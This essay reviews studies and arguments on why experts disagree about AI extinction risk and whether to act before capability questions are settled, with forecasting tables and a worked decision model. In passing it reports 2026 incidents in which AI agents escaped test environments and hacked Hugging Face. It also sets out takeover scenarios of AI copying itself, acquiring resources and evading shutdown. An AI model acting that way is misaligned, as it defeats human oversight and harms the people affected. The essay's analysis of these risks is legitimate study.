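This result applies to something close to strong AGI, and many arguments for loss of control depend on AI more capable than that. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering never.

The skeptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would need much better robotics to gain power over physical resources. They also put a 20 percent chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not deploying it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent. That last reason is about how people respond to AI, so not all of the 405-year difference is about capability.

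It is hard to say how much of the gap in risk this explains, because participants gave a year for displacement, not a probability that it would happen by 2100. Suppose the concerned group had given an 80 percent chance that AI capable of displacing humans arrives by then. Their estimate of the risk if such AI arrives would be 25 percent. If the skeptics had said 10 percent, theirs would be 1.2 percent, leaving a 21-fold gap. If they had said 1 percent, theirs would be 12 percent, leaving a gap of about twofold. Capability beyond the human level could therefore explain anything from a good part of the disagreement to most of it.

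Another survey question suggests that timing matters a great deal. Participants estimated the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

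The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100 percent. The groups are fairly close over the whole period, at 30 and 40 percent, but the concerned group expects most of the danger this century.

The two groups' forecasts of how AI might cause extinction by 2100 suggest that they also disagree about AI's goals. The median probability that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction was 0.03 percent among the skeptics and 0.5 percent among the concerned group, a 17-fold difference. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 0.02 percent among the skeptics and 12 percent among the concerned group, a 600-fold difference. Both routes require AI that can help kill everyone, so the much larger gap for AI acting on its own probably reflects disagreement about what AI would try to do. This is not conclusive, because an AI acting alone might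 also have to be more capable than one helping a terrorist.

None of these figures measures loss of control directly. A world where AI ruled billions of living people would not have counted as an existential catastrophe in this experiment, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast because they now thought such a takeover was more likely.

### Which evidence would move each group

The best near-term crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

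| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A compromise between their two probabilities gives a 22 percent chance of yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5 percent smaller than today's gap. Rosenberg and colleagues get 5.35 percent using a logarithmic measure.

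A yes answer would widen the gap between Blake and Yael in percentage points, so all of the expected narrowing comes from a no. The expected narrowing also depends on the two of them giving different probabilities for yes. By Yael's own figures, her estimate should stay at 22.9 percent on average. It falls in the calculation because the compromise probability used for yes is lower than hers.

The skeptics could not consistently have expected the answer to any question to change their estimates much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent.

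The groups also wanted different evidence. The table shows each group's median answers for several questions about what would happen by 2030:

| Question | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
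| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 65% | 25% / 16% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, presumably because that would mean convincing new evidence had appeared. The skeptics also wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI seeks power in practice, while the concerned group cared more about progress on alignment.

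Ordinary signs of AI progress would do little to change the skeptics' minds. Dangerous capabilities would change them, and so would a 100-fold drop within one month in the computing power needed for a leading result. Both groups saw such a drop as a sign of AI improving itself. Capability evidence is therefore relevant to this dispute, but only when it concerns danger or self-improvement.

Even when both sides care about a capability question, they may disagree about what the answer means. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave a 2 percent chance. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that AI this useful must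 be under control.

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics distrusted, and skeptics expected the world to change slowly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested instead that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. If so, the concerned group may not favor theory in general.

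### Disagreements in podcast interviews

Public arguments are another source of evidence about cruxes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, each summarized what every guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the arguments into conclusions and premises. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 combined their answers. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

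For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions from different speakers and classified 82 percent as contradictory. In each contradictory pair, they looked for conflicting premises and picked out the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
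|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (present or past) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining few percent concern definitions. Forecasts and causal claims make up a much larger share of the disagreements than of the claims in the arguments.

The 25.7 percent does not measure the share that concerns capability. A forecast that governments will ban AI is about the human response, while the claim that AI improving AI leads to an explosion is a capability premise expressed as cause and effect. The arguments include premises about both capability and goals. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while others argued that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it.

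Koçak and colleagues' example of an existential risk disagreement compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found three root disagreements:

- Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
- Can many good AI systems make catastrophic failures recoverable? (causal)
- Does the history of people developing countermeasures to new technology apply to risks that allow no recovery? (factual)

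The premises behind the disagreement about speed don't clearly conflict, although speed looks like the main crux because four other disagreements all followed from it. Someone could accept both LeCun's claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually and Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter malicious people. Yampolskiy also argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and slow progress would not remove that requirement. Evidence of a gradual takeoff would probably change Yampolskiy's mind much less than evidence of a sudden one might change LeCun's.

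### How much weight the studies can bear

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who strongly disagreed, so the 167-fold gap does not show how far apart AI experts usually are. They found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Each group had 11 people, too few to reliably rank most of the cruxes against one another.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37 percent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. Some also misjudged what would change their forecasts. They expected new policies to make little difference, but then lowered their forecasts because of policy attention.

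The podcast study covers far more people, but one host chose them all as guests. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. However, they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and their check did not cover the later judgments about which premises conflict. The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy suggests that those judgments deserve the most caution. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested partly on premises that the speakers had not stated.

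Koçak and colleagues point out that both studies trace the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs, not moral values. This is the best-supported finding, because the two studies use methods with different weaknesses. On capability, the evidence suggests that people disagree about what happens after AI reaches human level. Skeptics and concerned participants agreed about AI reaching that level but not about when it would displace humans.

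Both studies are also somewhat out of date. The experiment took place just after the release of GPT-4, and the podcast interviews end in March 2026, before the hacking incidents that July.

### Questions from 2023 that now have partial answers

One question in the experiment asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The Navier-Stokes result means the answer is yes. The skeptics had given this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group only 10 percent, so the result was more surprising to the group more worried about AI. But neither group had expected a yes to change its risk estimate much. If both predicted their own reactions correctly, one of the most impressive advances in AI since 2023 has barely changed their disagreement.

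The July 2026 incidents bear on questions the skeptics cared about more. One was whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power and its developers would then disable or destroy it. The listed examples included autonomous hacking, which fits the attack on Hugging Face, but stopping a test run might not count as disabling the model. The damage was far below the $1 billion or 10,000 deaths needed for even the first of the two escalating disasters.

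The question about alignment researchers remains open. Nate Soares is one of the five, and the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives little reason to think he has halved his estimate, so three of the other four would probably have to halve theirs.

The incidents resolve only part of the best crux. Agents that break into another company's systems have shown some ability to acquire resources, but an evaluator would also have to conclude that AI can copy itself and avoid deactivation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one version of the criteria would be much harder than the rest for models that need specialized hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. Even if the evaluator clearly concluded that AI could do all three, much of the disagreement would remain. The median skeptic expected to move to 1 percent,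 ten times their earlier estimate, while the median concerned participant expected to be at 25 percent.

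## Deciding whether to wait for answers

Answering even the best question that Rosenberg and colleagues found would barely narrow the disagreement about AI risk, and the answer may not come until the end of 2030. Governments and companies have to decide before then whether to take precautions while people still disagree about capability or wait until more is known.

### The case for waiting

Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made a detailed case for waiting in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They accept that a superintelligent AI could in theory wipe out humanity, but think this is too unlikely to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They would still fund some research on the risk, especially work with immediate benefits, such as detecting when an AI manipulates people.

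One of their reasons is that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can't study every risk at once. Asteroids have struck the Earth before and could threaten humanity, yet people spend relatively little on deflecting them, because a large strike is unlikely and problems such as climate change are more pressing.

Early measures may also target the wrong problem. Longer-range forecasts involve more unknowns, so rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence could do harm in the meantime. Restricting open-source releases, for example, might help keep an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

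Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. AI relies on people for electricity, chips and data centers. Before it could do without them, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. At each step, people could see the danger getting closer and intervene. Similarly, an AI could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control.

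The objection about targets is weaker now than it was in 2023, because regulators can study real agents that broke out of their test environments and so have something concrete to write rules about. The objection still counts against rules for systems far beyond today's.

### The case against waiting

Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, at DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and he puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. In his TIME essay, he says he expects the most basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

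According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the essay, Irving thinks a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He says AI companies already train for skills very close to these. If so, a company could make its systems dangerous through routine product improvements, without facing an obvious decision about whether to continue.

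Irving gives another reason in a 2026 interview with Tom Reed, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. While models are weaker than their supervisors, people can usually judge a model's work and correct its mistakes. Once models are stronger, they will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors, and nobody has data from that stage. Irving recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind model, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but wrote racist poems after researchers also trained it to write poetry. Good behavior might similarly fail to carry over when AI passes human level, and developers might not get a second try.

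Sparrow is weak evidence about superintelligence. If tests on weaker models reveal little about superhuman ones, bad behavior by weaker models, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is also less informative than it seems. But Irving's case for acting early depends only on uncertainty, and less informative evidence leaves us more uncertain.

The philosopher Richard Chappell looks for the least that anyone has to accept. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues roughly as follows:

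1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time, and reasonable people should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. (capability: level and date)
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. (AI goals and harm)
3. Even without a sudden jump in capability, people could gradually lose power to AI. (capability and human response)
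4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. (a claim about what people ought to do)

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. His argument relies on only a very modest premise about AI capabilities. Even Erdil, whose forecast is fairly cautious, puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 well above 1 percent.

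One commenter on the essay rejected even the 1 percent, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is tiny and that rapid progress doesn't show that the goal is near. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer did not appear until 1945. Chappell replied that people in Lovelace's position could have been 99 percent sure of hitting a hurdle and still been right to see a credible chance of rapid progress. That seems correct, and it shows that his first premise is a modest claim.

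The same commenter made a better objection: nobody can research or regulate a technology that doesn't exist, except by banning AI research altogether. Chappell leaves open what precautions people should take, and his argument gives little guidance on how much they should spend. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade and a 10 percent chance of then killing everyone, the risk is 0.1 percent. In a population of 8 billion, that is an expected loss of 8 million lives, which would justify a large effort if anyone knew of an effective one.

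Calculations like this remind critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Richards and colleagues object that treating a possible loss as infinite makes that risk look more important than all others, however improbable the loss is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, answers such objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He points out that nobody has to assume infinite losses and that the probabilities are not tiny. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-scale harm at 5 percent.

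*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) probably describes the same survey, which covered 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics thought the questions tilted toward alarm, and researchers have been badly wrong about AI before, so 5 percent is a rough guess, but it is still far too high for the comparison with Pascal. Bengio himself says such figures are not enough on their own to drive policy.

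His most important reply is that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, possibly decades, so a government that waits until it knows when AI will reach human level may have no time left. In response to the worry about targets, he agrees that rigid rules would work badly, but says a law can state general principles and let a regulator adapt them, as the US does with aviation. He accepts that caution might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, but thinks the delay is worth it to avoid losing everything.

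### The distraction argument

Acting early also takes attention away from other problems. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan thinks a rogue superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. He is more worried about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and about a few companies using fear of AI to shut everyone else out. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

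*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests this argument by writing out its premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

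For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. California's governor signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Erich Grunewald's finding that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk got more attention. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some tradeoffs, since work such as cleaning biased training data might do nothing about existential risk.

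This evidence shows that concern about present harms did not collapse, but not how much more it would have grown if nobody had mentioned extinction. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, people who claim that attention has moved from present harms to extinction should be able to point to some sign of it.

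How much the two concerns compete depends on the harm. Duncan's first worry overlaps heavily with loss of control, since better defenses against AI hacking would help whether the attacker was a criminal or a runaway agent. Police misuse of facial recognition overlaps with loss of control much less. Bengio adds that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want government oversight of AI companies, so they weaken their own side by fighting each other.

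### The checkpoint argument

According to the checkpoint argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They can decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is simple: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

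Swoboda and colleagues doubt the four checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. It would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money in financial markets, hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

This reply is fair against someone who grants that superintelligence will exist and then relies on an off switch. But it assumes a very capable system, and one only slightly better than people at some tasks might not be able to do any of those things. If AI improved slowly, people would pass many of the checkpoints while systems were still at that lower level, so the strength of the checkpoint argument depends on takeoff speed.

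The most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build superintelligence at all. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to prevent it. Recognizing the danger is difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and tools for looking inside a model can give misleading results. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who hopes these tools will "*demonstrate* misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Cooperation is also difficult, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

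The events of 2026 were a small test of whether people notice. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but OpenAI did not disclose this until late July, and the public learned only in August how serious it had been. People did notice in the end, and the harm was small. But a delay of two or three months is worrying when time horizons double in less than four months.

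### A worked decision

A simple example shows how reliable warnings have to be before waiting makes sense. A danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a precaution that costs 1 prevents an expected loss of 50 if it is. People who wait will learn whether the danger is real, but with probability w they will learn too late.

Acting now costs 1 whatever the truth is. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is, waiting costs 1 when the truth arrives in time and 50 when it doesn't:

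expected cost of waiting = 0.1 × [(1 − w) × 1 + w × 50] = 0.1 × (1 + 49w)

This is less than 1 only if w is below 9/49, or about 18 percent. So even though the danger is probably not real, waiting is the better choice only if people are more than about 82 percent likely to discover a real danger in time.

That standard is demanding because a warning has to appear early enough, people have to agree on what it means, and they have to act on it quickly. If each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, all three happen only 73 percent of the time, so w is 27 percent and acting now is better. False alarms make waiting worse. If a harmless future had a 20 percent chance of producing an alarm that led people to take the precaution, the expected loss from waiting would rise by 0.18, and w would have to be below about 15 percent for waiting to be better.

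The answer also depends on what the precaution costs and how likely the danger is. For a precaution with cost c, a loss L and a danger with probability p, waiting is better if w is below c(1 − p) ÷ [p(L − c)]. With the loss still at 50, the thresholds are:

| Cost of the precaution | Danger 1% likely | Danger 10% likely | Danger 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | Always wait | 18% | 4.8% |
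| 4 | Always wait | 78% | 20% |

"Always wait" means the precaution costs more than the loss it would prevent on average, so it isn't worth taking until someone knows more.

Reversibility matters because the danger in this example is probably not real. Suppose people could recover 80 percent of the precaution's cost if they learned there was no danger. Acting now would then cost 0.28 on average, and waiting would be better only if w were below about 4 percent. A law that nobody could repeal might instead cost 3 in a world without danger. Waiting would then be better for any w up to 55 percent.

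The example can also represent the worry about targets. Suppose an early precaution has only a 60 percent chance of working, while one designed later would certainly work. If people get only one attempt, waiting is better for any w below 59 percent. If they can replace a failed early measure once they know more, the threshold falls to 32 percent. This is why Bengio's adaptable regulator is valuable, although early action still looks worse than it did when the early precaution was sure to work.

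People can also pay for better warnings. If w is 30 percent, waiting costs 1.57. If spending 0.1 on monitoring cuts w to 10 percent, the total falls to 0.69, which is less than the cost of acting at once or of waiting without the extra monitoring. This supports the call in *Expert Comment* by two Oxford researchers, Osborne and Barez (2026), for better ways to measure AI safety. People who favor waiting should therefore want to spend more on monitoring.

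### Measures that both camps support

In November 2025, two groups with opposite forecasts published a list of what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The piece grew out of a two-day CSET workshop where Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

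The first five of their 11 points are about what will happen:

1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. People will move to other tasks as AI automates theirs, and AI will spread through the economy gradually.
2. Strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal.
3. AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
4. AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
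5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that nobody could create strong AGI just by scaling up models in a lab, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Both groups saw a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was much larger than the forecasters did.

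The other six points are about what to do:

6. Alignment is unsolved, so people should fund research on it, treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe.
7. Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments should strengthen protections for whistleblowers.
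9. Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The two groups still disagreed about whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI, so the *AI 2027* group considered alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor considered it only helpful. The *AI 2027* group also thought people might one day be right to hand important decisions to AI that had been rigorously proved safe, though nobody is close to that now. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI self-improvement would cause explosive growth in capabilities, but they agreed that rapid progress in secret would be a serious problem if it happened.

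Most of these measures are fairly cheap, and governments could reverse or adjust them. Several also make warnings more reliable, which the worked example showed can be worthwhile even when acting at once isn't. Henry makes a similar case for learning to read what goes on inside AI models. He considers this the right direction whatever the odds, but concedes that the odds should determine how much to spend on it. Similarly, the two groups could agree on audits and still disagree about whether to hire 20 auditors or 2,000.

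Measures like these may not be enough on their own. Swoboda and colleagues consider a related claim, that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as recklessness or malice. If so, people could prevent disaster by guarding against those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway. Even then, they may have to study extreme scenarios such as AI takeovers to find out which failings matter most. Before July 2026, for instance, few people would have put a poorly monitored test environment near the top of the list.

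### How the joint forecasts look in late 2026

A year later, some of the shared forecasts have held up much better than others:

| Forecast in the joint article | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, since AI has largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 |
| AI won't work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI | Doubtful, since the Hugging Face agents worked for days |
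| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics, where AI has solved Navier-Stokes and many other open problems |
| AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks in 2029 | Plausible, given how short the tasks are that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | No longer shared |

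The last row shows the most important change. Kokotajlo now thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, which is hard to reconcile with the joint forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave dates much earlier than the medians in the joint article. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less.

The policy half of the article has held up better. The incidents of July 2026 strengthened the case for treating every system as possibly misaligned and for monitoring AI before its release. The worry about secrecy also looks justified, given how much evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study. The two groups' forecasts have moved further apart, yet neither group has gained a reason to drop these measures. This is good evidence that the measures don't depend on settling who is right about capability. However, only six people signed the article, and others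 may think it asks for too much or far too little.

### Measures that depend on capability

A halt to AI development is different because it would give up whatever benefits the halted research would have brought, even if superintelligence is impossible. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* describes an October 2025 statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton among others, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. If superintelligence is impossible, the ban itself forbids nothing, but nobody knows which system would be the last safe one, so an effective ban would have to stop research well short of superintelligence. *Stop AI Now*, which calls for an immediate halt, compares AI to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see, and acknowledges that there may be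 no cliff.

The earlier table shows how much the case for a halt depends on capability. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would bring a 50 percent chance of disaster, and that a halt would cost 4. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence, the overall chance of disaster is 10 percent, and they should wait unless warnings are at least 78 percent likely to come too late. If they think there is a 60 percent chance, the overall chance of disaster is 30 percent and the threshold is only 20 percent. For a measure that costs 0.1, such as a basic reporting rule, the threshold is under 2 percent in both cases, so the capability forecast hardly affects the decision.

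This is a reason to be careful with claims that the exact probability is unimportant. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Henry quotes him as saying the following night that people need to be prepared whether they put the probability at 5, 50 or 90 percent. He is right about preparation, but the probability does affect whether to halt. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should reject the halt that causes a loss of 4, since it would prevent an average loss of only 2.5, while someone who puts it at 90 percent should start the halt immediately unless warnings are almost perfect.

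Supporters of a halt can also argue that it would cost less than people expect. In his interview with Reed, Irving says businesses have barely learned to use current models, so the economy could keep growing for years if companies stopped training new ones. He concedes that stronger models would be even more useful. If he is right and the cost falls from 4 to 1, the threshold for a 10 percent danger falls from 78 to 18 percent. But a halt might let powerful chips pile up and make later progress more sudden, as McAleese warned, which would offset part of the benefit.

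Countries would have to trust each other too. Bengio says a treaty needs a common interest and a way to verify compliance, and verification is hard because software is easy to hide. One possible solution is to build controls into the advanced chips that AI training requires, which only a few companies make. Irving is more hopeful about coordination and thinks an agreement among fewer than ten company and political leaders could be enough to slow development.

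Governments and companies have options between doing nothing and a worldwide halt. Irving suggests that any country can build defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons on its own. Companies could also pause for a few months before an especially dangerous training run and move staff and computing power to safety work. A short pause is cheaper and easier to reverse than a long one, but it helps only if people recognize the dangerous run in advance.

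A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. Suppose a clear warning comes two years before a disaster. A parliament that needs four years to write a law and set up a regulator would be too late if it started then, but an existing regulator that needs three months to apply an existing law would have plenty of time. If the capability never arrives, such a law avoids most of the harm a halt would do. But someone has to choose the right capability and measure it reliably, and if the threshold is too high, the law would be no better than waiting.
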